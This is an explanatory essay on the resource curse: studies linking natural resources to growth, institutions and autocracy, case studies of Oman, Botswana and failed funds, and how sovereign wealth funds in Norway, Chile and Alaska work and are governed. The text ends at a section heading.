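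Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte reached nearly the opposite conclusion by separating dependence on resources from abundance. According to NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), they found that countries with abundant resources tended to grow faster and have better institutions. They argue that conflict and poor institutions make countries dependent on resources by keeping other industries from developing. But measures of abundance can also be biased, because companies may explore more where governments are stable and property is safe, making well-governed countries seem richer in minerals.

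Economists using different methods have reached very different results. *Natural Resources and Economic Growth* (Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov, 2016) combined 605 estimates from 43 studies. About 40% of papers on the subject had found that resources slow growth, 40% that they have no effect and 20% that they help. Researchers and journals may prefer striking results, which would exaggerate the average published effect. After adjusting for this publication bias and for differences in method, Havranek and colleagues found only weak support for a resource curse.

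A larger review, Dauvin and Guerreiro's *The Paradox of Plenty*, combined 1,419 estimates from 69 studies. It found a mild curse that affected only developing countries and disappeared where institutions were best. The two reviews are compatible, because the average effect across all countries can be close to zero even if resources harm some of them. Most of the original studies share a flaw that neither review can correct.

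### When institutions make the difference

*Institutions and the Resource Curse* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik) argues that the same resources can raise or lower a country's income depending on its institutions. In the paper's model, business people choose between running a productive firm and "grabbing", which is working full time to get a share of the resource rent, for example through political connections. Institutions determine how much more of the rent a grabber gets than a producer.

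Suppose 100 business people each earn $10,000 from production and share $500,000 of oil rent equally, so each has an income of $15,000. Suppose also that institutions let someone who gives up production to grab rent take 2.5 times a producer's share of it. The first person to switch would get only $12,500, so nobody switches. If the rent doubles to $1 million, a producer has an income of $20,000, but the first grabber would get $25,000, so some people give up production.

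Producers in the model are also one another's customers, so when some leave, the others sell less and have more reason to leave too. Total income can therefore end up lower than before the rent increased.

The researchers measure institutions by *λ*, a producer's share of the rent divided by a grabber's. Everyone keeps producing as long as *λ* is at least

*λ*\* = *R*/(*R* + *Nπ*),

where *R* is the total rent, *N* is the number of business people and *π* is what each would earn from production if all of them produced. In the example, *λ* is 1/2.5, or 0.4. The required level is one-third when the rent is $500,000 and one-half when it is $1 million. Institutions that could cope with a small windfall may therefore fail when a larger one arrives.

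To test the theory, Mehlum and colleagues used Sachs and Warner's data on 87 countries from 1965 to 1990. They measured institutional quality on a scale from 0 to 1, averaging five ratings from a company that assesses political risk for investors. The ratings covered the rule of law, the quality of the bureaucracy, corruption, the risk that the government would seize property and the risk that it would break contracts. They then let the effect of resource exports on growth vary with this score:

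effect on growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality.

The effect is zero at a score of 14.34/15.40, or about 0.93. Only 15 of the 87 countries had institutions good enough to avoid the curse by this standard, and all 15 were wealthy. The table applies the formula to six countries.

| Country | Institutional quality | Resource exports as a share of national income, 1970 | Estimated change in yearly growth if that share were 10 points higher | Actual yearly growth per person, 1965–1990 |
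|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 0.37 | 11% | −0.9 points | 4.7% |
| Zambia | 0.41 | 54% | −0.8 points | −1.9% |
| Venezuela | 0.56 | 24% | −0.6 points | −0.8% |
| Malaysia | 0.69 | 37% | −0.4 points | 4.5% |
| Botswana | 0.70 | 5% | −0.4 points | 5.7% |
| Norway | 0.96 | 10% | almost none | 3.1% |

Even a country with a perfect score for its institutions would gain only about 0.1 points of growth from a 10-point increase in resource exports. These estimates suggest that good institutions prevent harm, but they offer little evidence that good institutions turn resources into a large benefit.

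The 0.93 threshold is also very uncertain. When Mehlum and colleagues counted only minerals, which are easier to loot than farmland, the estimated threshold was about 0.60. When they left out African countries, the role of institutions was no longer statistically significant. Indonesia and Malaysia grew quickly with institutional scores well below 0.93, perhaps because both were open to trade for most of the period.

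The causation may also run the other way, with growth improving institutions. In one of the paper's checks, the rule-of-law score dates from 1982, more than halfway through the period of growth it is supposed to explain. Mehlum and colleagues cite Boschini and others, who tried to isolate the effect of institutions using latitude and the share of people who speak a European language. The result held up, but part of it became statistically insignificant when Boschini's team used the death rates of early colonial settlers instead.

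*Institutions and the resource curse* (Hodler, Lechner and Raschky, 2023) avoids some of the problems of comparing whole countries by studying 3,800 districts in 42 sub-Saharan countries. About 6% of the districts had a mine. Its machine-learning method repeatedly sorts districts into groups with similar geography, population and government, compares mining with non-mining districts in each group, and averages the results. The study measures economic activity by each district's brightness in night-time satellite images.

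When mineral prices were low, mining raised a district's economic output by an estimated 5% and its chance of a violent conflict in a given year by 8 percentage points. When prices were high, mining raised output by about 15% and the chance of conflict by about 14 points. Where institutions were better, mining brought more economic growth and a smaller increase in conflict.

However, better institutions did not consistently improve the effects of a price rise. Hodler and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to change careers because of a price rise than because of a new mine, since the price rise may not last. If so, institutions may offer less protection against sudden, temporary windfalls than against lasting ones. Arezki and Brückner, by contrast, found that countries with less ethnic polarization gained more from price windfalls, but Hodler and colleagues studied districts,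 which cannot show what a national government does with the extra revenue.

The district results are limited because many mining districts had no close match among the other districts, and the lights may come partly from the mines themselves.

### Whether oil keeps autocrats in power

A country can avoid slow growth and still suffer politically. A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents rather than from taxing its people's work. The political scientist Michael Ross argues that oil helps autocrats stay in power because they can keep taxes low and still pay their supporters.

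Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) disputed the claim that natural resources promote autocracy. A country's history or culture might make it both autocratic and dependent on oil, so comparing oil states with other states can mislead. Haber and Menaldo instead compared each country with its own past, using data from as far back as 1800. They found no sign that resources had made countries less democratic. They also examined 53 countries that relied on resources and concluded that 45 had benefited politically or been unaffected.

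Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and found that the result depends on the period. Before 1918, no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person a year, in 2007 prices. Four did in 1949, and 49 did in 2006. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the rent from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalized the industry or negotiated better contracts, which gave rulers control of the money.

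Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and five times the rate of countries that produced at least $500 worth of oil per person. Andersen and Ross also point out that, without a comparison group, Haber and Menaldo's 53 countries cannot show whether resources mattered. Most of the 53 became more democratic, but countries without oil made much more progress.

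The case for a change around 1980 is fairly strong. There was a historical reason to expect it, and the result was similar whichever year from 1982 to 1990 the researchers used as the dividing line. In 2017, Lall found the same pattern after using statistical methods to fill gaps in the data. But democracy also spread through Latin America and eastern Europe in those years, while many of the largest oil producers were Arab monarchies. Comparing countries with their own past does not fully remove the effects of a regional wave like this.

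Oil seems to do less political harm where democracy already exists. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) found that windfalls had no effect on the political system of democracies but tended to make autocracies more autocratic. Similarly, deposits in offshore accounts rose with the oil price only in oil-rich autocracies. Venezuela may be an exception. It had been a democracy for four decades when Hugo Chávez took office in 1999, and high oil prices later helped pay for the programmes that kept him popular as he weakened the courts and the press.

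### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Autocracies can also use similar amounts of oil money very differently. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) reports that Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 in resource rents per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Each country had been under a single ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where a small group around the president controlled the oil money, it fell from 263 to 109, still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

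The comparison is somewhat unfair to Equatorial Guinea, whose government had far less time to build clinics and schools. Oman began exporting oil in 1967, but Equatorial Guinea did not produce large amounts until the mid-1990s. Even so, by 2010 Equatorial Guinea had received oil money for about 15 years, and public health there had improved little.

Oman's government at first spent little on its people. In 1968, Sultan Said bin Taimur spent 75% of the budget on defence, 1.3% on health and 0.8% on education. He feared that schooling would lead to rebellion and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

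A rebellion began in Oman's southern region of Dhofar in 1965. It later became openly Marxist and aimed to overthrow the whole government, and in 1970 a second group began attacks in the north. That July, Qaboos deposed his father, the sultan, with British support. Government spending more than doubled by 1971, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Oil revenue was growing so fast that Qaboos could expand the army at the same time. By 1976 he had defeated the rebels.

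Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers with oil money share it when a mass movement threatens to take over the central government. Spending on schools and clinics can win back the movement's supporters, and oil lets a ruler pay for it without raising taxes or cutting the army. Separatists are harder to buy off this way because they want their own state.

Researchers tested this idea on countries around the world. Oil-rich countries that faced a movement threatening the central government had secondary school enrolment about 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than similar countries without one. Access to health care and education also became more equal. Separatist movements in oil-rich countries had no consistent benefit, and neither did movements of either kind in countries with little oil.

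Such threats do not occur at random, and the result held clearly only for left-wing movements, which usually demand redistribution. Britain's influence also makes Oman an unusual case. But the theory explains why a ruler might share a windfall even without strong courts or competitive elections. Omanis got schools and hospitals, but repression also increased, and they gained no power to remove the sultan.

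### How Botswana used its diamonds

Botswana is the best-known African country to have escaped the resource curse. Its income per person grew by 5.7% a year from 1965 to 1990, faster than in any other country in Mehlum and colleagues' data except South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Diamonds came to supply about 40% of its GDP. Yet Botswana is classed as resource-poor in the data, which use exports from 1970, a year before its first large diamond mine opened. Comparisons of resource-rich countries based on that single year therefore leave Botswana out.

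Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson attribute Botswana's success to its institutions. Before independence, Tswana chiefs had to discuss important decisions at public assemblies where men could criticize them. Britain interfered relatively little with these assemblies. The leaders who took over at independence in 1966 were mostly cattle owners, who stood to gain from secure property rights and good access to export markets.

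Botswana settled who owned its minerals before the diamond money arrived. A 1967 law transferred mineral rights from the tribes to the national government. The country's first large diamond deposit lay in the territory of President Seretse Khama's tribe, so the law prevented his closest supporters from claiming it. The government later obtained a half share in the diamond company and spent much of the revenue on roads, schools and clinics.

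Geology probably helped Botswana, whose diamonds lie in deep deposits that only a large company can mine, so the government could easily monitor and tax production. In Sierra Leone, people with shovels could dig diamonds out of riverbeds, and rebels used the diamonds to pay for a civil war. It is hard to tell how much of Botswana's success came from its institutions and how much from its geology, its leaders or luck. The success was also incomplete. Inequality remained very high, one party governed until 2024, and the economy still depended heavily on diamonds.

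### Building institutions after the money arrives

At independence, Botswana had almost no modern administration, 22 university graduates and about 12 kilometres of paved road. The government kept experienced foreign officials until it had trained enough of its own, and diamond revenue paid for much of that training. A country can therefore build administrative skill after a windfall begins. But Botswana's leaders already faced some limits on their power, as did leaders in Norway, which was a stable democracy long before it found oil.

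It seems harder to create such limits once rulers control the money. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?*, describe a "double resource curse", in which resources do more harm where institutions are bad and also make those institutions worse. Cross-country data only weakly support the second effect, since Sachs and Warner found at most a small link between resources and the quality of institutions. The Brazilian audits are better evidence that extra money can make officials behave worse, but they concern towns, not national constitutions.

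Oman shows that a government can expand public services quickly under pressure, but doing so does not necessarily make the state more capable in other ways. Eibl and Hertog found no systematic improvement in state capacity after threats like those Oman faced. They suggest that dealing with a rebellion and providing welfare may occupy administrators who could otherwise have improved tax collection or regulation.

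Political reform may become easier when oil revenue falls. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Many countries without oil also became more democratic, but 15 years after the peak, the 36 countries' democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the general trend, and by about 20 points among larger producers. Falling oil revenue may have left rulers with less money to buy support, although an economic crisis could also have turned people against them.

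## Sovereign wealth funds and spending rules

Nigeria spent its oil money faster than its ports and ministries could handle, and Mozambique borrowed against gas it had not yet sold. A sovereign wealth fund lets a government save such income and spend it decades later. Many funds also have a spending rule, a published limit on how much of a windfall or fund the government may spend each year. Norway's fund, the largest in the world, is often the model for new oil producers and for proposals to put income from AI into a public fund.

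### How Norway's fund works

Norway found its first large oil field in 1969, created its oil fund by law in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996. The fund is officially called the Government Pension Fund Global, although it pays no pensions directly.

The Norwegian state earns oil money by taxing oil companies, owning stakes in oil fields and collecting dividends from Equinor, the oil company it majority-owns. This income, minus the state's own oil expenses, goes into the fund. Parliament then passes a budget in which non-oil spending exceeds non-oil revenue, and the fund covers the gap. In May, the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Revised National Budget* (2026) put the year's net oil income at 686 billion kroner and the gap at 466 billion. The remaining 219 billion would stay in the fund.

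Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, invests the fund's money. The finance ministry tells it to hold about 70% in shares and sets an index of thousands of companies and bonds for it to follow closely. The bank chooses individual investments without asking ministers. According to the government's 2026 white paper on the fund, about 97% of the fund's value comes from the money paid in and the return on that index, so stock-picking accounts for very little of it.

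The fund held 22,683 billion kroner in June 2026, according to *The investments*, a half-year report from NBIM, the arm of the central bank that runs it. By then the state had paid in 6,285 billion and taken out 687 billion, and the investments had returned 15,210 billion. Most of the rest came from a fall in the krone, which raised the value of foreign assets in kroner. By the end of September the fund's value had fallen to 22,014 billion, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about 3.9 million kroner for each resident.

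Norway's fund is part of the budget, so the state saves only what remains after it has paid its bills. Some other countries put money into a fund while borrowing to cover a deficit. In 2015, Ghana sold a bond at 10.75% interest while it was putting oil money into low-yielding savings. A country that earns 3% on $1 billion of savings and pays 10% on $1 billion of debt would save $70 million a year by using the savings to repay the debt.

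### What the spending rule allows

Suppose a country receives a one-off gain of 100 and invests it at a real return, meaning a return after inflation, of 3% a year. It can spend 3 a year indefinitely and still have 100. If it spends 10 a year, the first year's return covers only 3 of the 10, so the fund falls to 93. The next year's return is smaller, and the money runs out in about 12 years. A fund of *W* that earns a real return of *r* and pays out a fixed amount *s* lasts

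*T* = −ln(1 − *rW*/*s*)/ln(1 + *r*)

years, as long as *s* is larger than *rW*. The country that spends 10 a year gets about 120 in total. At 3 a year it would need 40 years to get as much, but it would still own the original 100.

This works only if the government guesses the return correctly. If the fund earns 2% and the government keeps taking a fixed 3 a year, the money runs out after about 55 years. Norway avoids this danger by spending a percentage of the fund's current value. With a 2% return and 3% withdrawals, the fund would shrink by 1% a year and spending would shrink with it. The fund would never run out, but after 50 years it would be worth only about 60.

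In 2001 Norway's government set average spending at 4% of the fund, its estimate of the long-run real return. It cut the figure to 3% in 2017 because it expected lower returns. Returns have so far been higher than estimated. NBIM reports an average real return of 4.5% a year since 1998, after costs, and 6.2% over the past ten years.

The limit applies to the "structural" deficit, which leaves out temporary changes in items such as tax revenue, so the government can spend more in a recession and less in a boom. For 2026 the structural deficit is 579 billion kroner, or 2.7% of the fund's value at the start of the year.

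A percentage rule also ties the budget to the world's stock markets. If a fund of 22,000 billion kroner lost a third of its value, 3% of it would fall from 660 billion to 440 billion. That 220 billion difference is about a tenth of what the Norwegian state spends each year outside the oil sector. The government can spread such a cut over several years, and its white paper advises withdrawing well below 3% in normal years. In the first three months of 2026 the fund lost 1,270 billion kroner, more than twice the year's planned spending. It then gained about twice as much as it had lost in the next three.

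### Why Norway invests the money abroad

NBIM invests the whole fund outside Norway, which reduces Dutch disease. Norway sells its oil for dollars and euros. If the government exchanged all that money for kroner and spent it at home, it would push up the krone and Norwegian wages. Buying foreign shares with the money avoids both effects.

If a country with a $50 billion economy receives $10 billion a year in oil income and the government spends it all at home, this immediately adds demand worth 20% of the economy. If the government instead saves the money abroad and spends 3% of the fund each year, it adds only $300 million, or 0.6%, in the first year, and each further deposit adds another $300 million. After 20 years the extra spending reaches $6 billion, or 12% of the economy if it has not grown. Other exporters still face the pressure, but they have had two decades to adjust.

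Saving abroad does not reduce the other cause of Dutch disease, the oil industry's own demand for workers and equipment. Norwegian companies invested 283 billion kroner in oil and gas extraction and pipelines in 2025, and other exporters had to compete with them for engineers.

Investing only abroad also makes favouritism harder. A minister cannot have the fund buy a failing shipyard in a marginal constituency. Anyone who wants public money for the shipyard has to ask for it in the budget, where parliament can compare it with spending on hospitals and roads.

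Norway's approach suits a country that was already rich. The economists Frederick van der Ploeg and Anthony Venables argue that a poor country should use more of a windfall early, to repay expensive debt and invest at home. A road or a power station may return far more than 3% where both are scarce. But the government must be able to choose good projects and supervise them, and the record in Nigeria and Venezuela suggests that many governments cannot.

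### When a growing fund allows growing spending

Norwegian governments have mostly kept to the rule, and it has allowed them to spend much more. At the end of 2012 the fund held 3,825 billion kroner, according to the Norwegian government's *Even a rich nation can bleed dry*, and 4% of that was 153 billion. By September 2026, 3% of the fund was 660 billion. The increase has been especially fast in the past few years:

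| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund at the start of the year, billion kroner | 15,761 | 19,735 | 21,258 |
| Fund money spent, billion kroner | 412 | 511 | 579 |
| Share of the fund | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Share of the economy outside oil and shipping | 9.9% | 11.6% | 12.6% |

Spending from the fund, adjusted for inflation, rose by about 30% in two years but hardly changed as a share of the fund. The fund now pays for about 27% of the state budget.

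In his 2025 book *The Country That Became Too Rich*, Martin Bech Holte, an economist and former McKinsey consultant, argued that this easy money is harming Norway because it has made the state wasteful and the economy unproductive. Within eight weeks, the book had a print run of 53,000 copies in a country of fewer than six million people, according to Books from Norway's *The country that got too rich*. Slashdot's *Can a Country Be Too Rich?* summarises evidence from the debate, including that Norway has had the slowest productivity growth of any wealthy country over two decades and that its workers take an average of 27.5 sick days a year, the most in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway also spends about $20,000 a year on each student, compared with an OECD average of $14,000, but its test scores have fallen below the average.

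These facts fit Bech Holte's argument but do not prove it. Norwegian workers have received full pay from their first day of illness since 1978, long before the fund existed. Test scores have fallen in many rich countries, and productivity growth has slowed in most of them. Norway's oil industry also slumped after the oil price collapsed in 2014. Sweden and Denmark are the obvious countries to compare with Norway, but neither has as large an oil industry, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the fund from those of oil.

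Øystein Olsen, a former governor of the central bank, responded with the book *Our Rich Country*, written with Eivind Thomassen. OMFIF's *Is Norway too rich for its own good?* describes it as a counterargument to Bech Holte's claims. Bech Holte warns that new taxes and hostile language are driving away private owners who risk their own capital. Gunnar Eskeland, an economist at the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), is more sympathetic to this claim in NHH's *Government wealth can weaken private effort* (2025). He thinks Norwegians should debate whether public wealth has made them care less about such owners.

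The argument about waste is the most plausible part of the case, because a spending limit based on the fund's size can grow faster than the country's ability to use the money well. Share prices can rise by 20% in a year, which is faster than a country can add good projects and trained teachers. In 2025 the government's spending rose by 4.1% in real terms, while the economy outside oil and shipping grew by 1.8%.

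The 2027 budget shows how parties use the spending that the rule allows. The government asked for 608.4 billion kroner, again 2.7% of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). Its partners in parliament then secured another 7.4 billion. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026) lists the agreed measures, including cheaper diesel, a monthly public transport pass for 499 kroner and childcare for at most 1,000 kroner a month. Voters will expect such benefits to continue even if the fund shrinks.

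Norway can still turn down a bad project. In May 2026 the government proposed abandoning a ship tunnel through the Stad peninsula. Abandoning it would save 8.6 billion kroner over time. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg said the state must be ready to reject projects that cost too much.

### How easily parliament can change the rules

Norwegian law allows money to leave the fund only for the state budget and only if parliament votes for it. The 3% figure is a guideline that most parties support, not a legal limit. Governments spent more than 4% in several of the rule's first years and more than 3% during the pandemic in 2020. The main penalty for breaking the guideline is criticism from economists, the press and other parties.

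Parliament changed another of the fund's rules within a day. Under guidelines from 2004, an independent Council on Ethics advised the central bank to exclude companies that contributed to serious abuses. In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar because Israel was using the company's bulldozers in Gaza, and the US State Department said it was "very troubled", according to Reuters' *Norway pauses wealth fund’s ethical divestments*. Early on 4 November the minority Labour government proposed to pause such sales while it reviewed the guidelines. Parliament agreed the same day by 85 votes to 17, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025), although Labour's usual allies opposed the pause.

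Stoltenberg feared that the Caterpillar case would become a model for other companies that work for Israel, among them Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. The fund might then have had to sell technology shares worth as much as $230 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025). Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the Council on Ethics in protest, said in Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025) that these shares were never at risk. The pause came before either view could be tested.

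Norway now has a financial reason to avoid restraining large technology companies. Technology made up 32% of its sovereign wealth fund's shares in June 2026, and the fund pays for more than a quarter of the government's budget. A government that saves by owning shares in the world's largest companies loses money when it or anyone else restrains them.

A state commission led by Svein Gjedrem, another former central bank governor, proposed permanent changes in October 2026. As NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) explains, the Council on Ethics would still assess companies but no longer recommend what to do about them. The central bank would decide what to do, and would normally try to influence a company before selling its shares. The commission also wants to let the fund buy shares in some makers of nuclear weapons from allied countries. The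 opinion article *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* (Schjerva, 2026) argues that the large technology companies may in practice be largely safe from exclusion.

*Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that a Green politician called the nuclear proposal "completely crazy", while the right-wing Progress Party welcomed it. The government still has to consult the public and put a proposal to parliament. Norway's constraints are therefore weak in law but fairly strong in practice, because politicians have to argue in public for every change.

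### Chile's expert panels

Chile's copper savings are small compared with its yearly revenue, so a percentage of the fund would be a poor guide to spending. Its government instead needs to estimate how much of this year's copper income will last. Ministers have a reason to be optimistic, because a higher estimate lets them spend more. The economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official budget forecasts in 33 countries and found that they were too optimistic on average, especially during booms.

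Chile relies on outsiders for the forecasts that a government would be most tempted to skew. Since the early 2000s, independent experts on a panel have each estimated the average copper price over the next ten years. The finance ministry drops the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest. A second panel supplies the figures for estimating how much the economy would produce in a normal year. The ministry then calculates what revenue would be at that copper price and normal output, and bases spending on the result.

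Suppose, with invented numbers, that each 10 cents on the price of a pound of copper brings the treasury $300 million a year. If copper sells for $3 and the panel expects an average of $2, the government has to save the extra $3 billion. If the price drops to $1.50, it can spend $1.5 billion more than it collects.

Chile's system held up under pressure when copper rose from under $1 a pound in 2003 to about $4 in 2008. Students, doctors and public employees demanded a share of the money. Finance minister Andrés Velasco refused to spend most of it and became unpopular. By the end of 2008 the country had about $20 billion in its stabilization fund. When the financial crisis hit, the government used almost half of the fund within a year to cover lost revenue and pay for a large stimulus. Velasco became one of the country's most popular politicians.

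The panels can stop a minister from inventing a high copper price, but experts tend to follow the market. Their long-run price rose from about $1 a pound for the 2006 budget to about $3 for the 2012 budget. The panels also cannot stop a government from choosing to run a deficit. Each new government sets its own target for the structural balance, and several have loosened or missed it. Chile spent most of its stabilization fund during the pandemic, and its public debt rose from about 4% of GDP in 2007 to about 40% in the 2020s.

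### Three funds that failed

Chad had one of the strictest laws ever written for an oil windfall. In the late 1990s it needed a pipeline of more than 1,000 kilometres to carry its oil through Cameroon to the sea. Exxon and its partners would not invest in such an unstable country without the World Bank's involvement, and the bank wanted a guarantee that the oil would help the poor.

Under a law passed in 1999, Chad's oil royalties and dividends went first to an account in London. The government had to put 10% into a fund for future generations. Of the rest, 80% had to go to priorities such as health, education and roads, 15% to the general budget, and 5% to the region that produced the oil. A committee that included members of parliament, a judge and civil society groups had to approve the spending.

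The law had gaps from the start. It covered only the first three oil fields and left out oil companies' income tax, which later became very large. President Idriss Déby's government also spent part of an early $25 million bonus on weapons.

Oil began to flow in 2003. By the end of 2005 Déby faced a rebellion, and parliament rewrote the law to abolish the fund for future generations, double the share for the general budget to 30% and add security to the list of priorities. The World Bank suspended its loans and had the London account frozen, but Déby threatened to shut off the oil, and the two sides soon reached a compromise. Military spending rose several-fold. In 2008 Chad repaid its pipeline loans early and the World Bank withdrew from the project.

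An agreement that depends on a government's need for help will last only as long as that need. The World Bank had the most influence over Chad before the pipeline existed, when the country could not get its oil to market without outside help. Once the oil companies had spent about $4 billion, they could not move the pipeline, and high oil prices gave Déby enough money to do without the bank.

Libya's fund had tens of billions of dollars but little protection from the people around its ruler. Muammar Gaddafi's government set up the Libyan Investment Authority in 2006, with a small and inexperienced staff. In early 2008 the fund paid Goldman Sachs about $1.2 billion for bets on share prices, and the bets later expired worthless. A London court rejected the fund's claim that Goldman had exploited it. Another bank, Société Générale, admitted in a 2018 American case that it had paid a broker more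 than $90 million to win business from Libyan state institutions, and that the broker had passed some of the money to officials.

The United Nations froze most of the assets of Libya's sovereign wealth fund in 2011, during the uprising against Gaddafi. Rival governments later named different chairmen, and English judges had to decide who could speak for the fund. The freeze probably saved much of the money from whichever faction held the capital, protection that no Libyan institution could provide. But for years it also kept the managers from reinvesting cash, which cost Libya a great deal in lost returns.

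Malaysia's 1MDB was called a sovereign wealth fund but had almost no wealth of its own. The government founded it in 2009 to attract investment, and it raised most of its money by borrowing, including $6.5 billion from bonds that Goldman Sachs arranged. American prosecutors later concluded that officials and their associates had stolen more than $4.5 billion between 2009 and 2015. They spent the money on property, paintings, a yacht and the film *The Wolf of Wall Street*, and about $681 million reached the bank account of Prime Minister Najib Razak.

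Najib was prime minister, finance minister and chairman of the fund's board of advisers. The fund's articles required the prime minister's written consent for major decisions, so the person best placed to stop the theft was one of those who gained from it. As investigations advanced in 2015, Najib replaced the attorney general and dismissed the deputy prime minister, who had criticised the fund. The government classified the auditor-general's report as an official secret. Journalists and foreign investigators did most to expose the theft, and Malaysian courts convicted Najib only after he had lost the 2018 election.

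A spending rule would not have helped much at Malaysia's 1MDB, where the problem was theft. The fund differed from Norway's mainly in who controlled the investments and who could see them. Norway's managers buy listed shares at public prices and publish every holding. 1MDB put money into private deals with little-known partners, so outsiders struggled to tell a bad investment from a fake one.

### What the Santiago Principles require

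Sovereign wealth funds have a common code of conduct, meant mainly to reassure the countries where they invest rather than to prevent theft. In 2007 and 2008, funds from Asia and the Gulf bought large stakes in struggling Western banks, and politicians in Washington and Europe suspected political motives. Countries with such funds responded by agreeing on the code, a set of 24 voluntary principles, in Santiago in 2008 with help from the IMF.

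Under the Santiago Principles, each fund should have a sound legal basis and a clear, publicly stated purpose. It should disclose its general approach to deposits, withdrawals and spending, and have independent auditors check its accounts every year. Its owner, governing body and managers should have separate roles, and the managers should be free to run the investments independently. They should choose investments on financial grounds and publicly disclose any other aims that play a part.

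The principles do not specify how much a country should save or spend. Under them, a fund should prepare an annual report but need not publish it in full. It should also disclose "relevant" financial information, but the fund decides what is relevant. Funds assess their own compliance, and no outside body can punish one that breaks the rules. Every principle is also subject to the laws of the fund's own country.

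Libya and Equatorial Guinea both belonged to the group that drafted the principles. An honest finance minister can use them to learn what good practice looks like, and a journalist can use them to ask why a fund has not followed it. The principles offer little protection against a ruler who controls the fund, the auditors and the courts.

### Whether funds improve results

Countries with funds often handle resource income better than countries without them, but cautious governments may also be more likely to create a fund. Jeffrey Davis and colleagues at the IMF checked in 2001 whether government spending followed resource income less closely after a fund was in place, and found no clear change. In some countries, spending had been cautious before the fund existed. In 2008, Rolando Ossowski and colleagues, also at the IMF, found that having a fund or a fiscal rule made no clear difference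 to oil producers' budgets once they allowed for the quality of institutions and other differences.

Some later studies are more favourable to stabilization funds. The IMF economist Naotaka Sugawara studied 68 resource-rich countries from 1988 to 2012 and found that spending fluctuated roughly a tenth less in those with funds. Better political institutions and fiscal rules were also linked to steadier spending. Ghiath Shabsigh and Nadeem Ilahi compared 15 oil producers over about 30 years and found lower and more stable inflation in those with funds.

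None of these studies can fully separate the effect of a fund from the kind of government that creates one. They also measure stability more than welfare. A government can spend the same amount every year and still waste it, and steady budgets are not evidence that officials steal less.

The most likely benefit of a fund with public accounts and a known limit is a modest one: overspending becomes easier to notice. This helps when voters, opposition parties or courts can do something about it. Chad's parliament abolished its savings fund in a single vote, and few Chadians had anything immediate to lose. Alaska's oil dividend, by contrast, gives voters a personal reason to object.

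## Dividends, taxes and public audits

The Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) lists this year's payment to each eligible Alaskan as $1,200, including $200 for energy costs. Nearly 600,000 people qualify, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). People who expect such a payment every year have a reason to care what politicians do with the fund that pays it. Paying taxes may give people a similar reason to watch how officials spend, and a published audit can show them what officials have done.

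### How Alaska's dividend works

Alaska earned about $900 million in 1969 by selling drilling rights at Prudhoe Bay, and legislators soon spent it. As Jones and Marinescu (2022) recount in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, voters responded by creating the Permanent Fund, to save part of the oil money for later residents and limit what politicians could spend. A constitutional amendment passed in 1976 requires the state to deposit at least a quarter of its mineral royalties in the fund. Legislators cannot spend this principal unless voters amend the constitution again, but they can spend the fund's investment earnings by a simple majority vote.

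Alaska's Permanent Fund began with a deposit of $734,000 in 1977 and has grown to $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). Since 1982 the state has paid a yearly dividend to nearly everyone who has lived there for at least a year, including children. The original formula paid out roughly half of the fund's average yearly income over the previous five years. By 2016, a year's oil deposits equaled only 0.6% of the fund's value, so its income depended much more on world markets than on Alaska's own economy.

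### Whether people work less

Lottery winners cut back on work, so a payment to everyone could shrink a whole state's workforce. Nearly all Alaskans received the dividend, so Jones and Marinescu could not compare recipients with non-recipients. They instead built a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. They chose the weights so that this average resembled Alaska in employment, industry, age and education from 1977 to 1981, then compared the two from 1982 to 2014.

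The share of people with a job was only 0.1 percentage points higher in the real Alaska than in the mix of states used for comparison. The share working part-time, which was compared with a different mix of states, was 1.8 points higher, an increase of 17%. Married women seem to account for much of that increase. Some full-time workers may have cut their hours, or people without jobs may have taken part-time ones.

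Jones and Marinescu suggest that Alaskans created jobs by spending their dividends locally, which made up for some people working less. The Swedish lottery results imply that the dividend would have lowered employment by about 1.7 percentage points if it had no effect on local spending. The margin of error for employment runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3, so the data cannot exclude a fall of that size, though they make a collapse in employment unlikely. The average family received about $3,900 a year, far too little to live on, and a much larger payment might have a different effect.

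### Whether voters protect the fund or drain it

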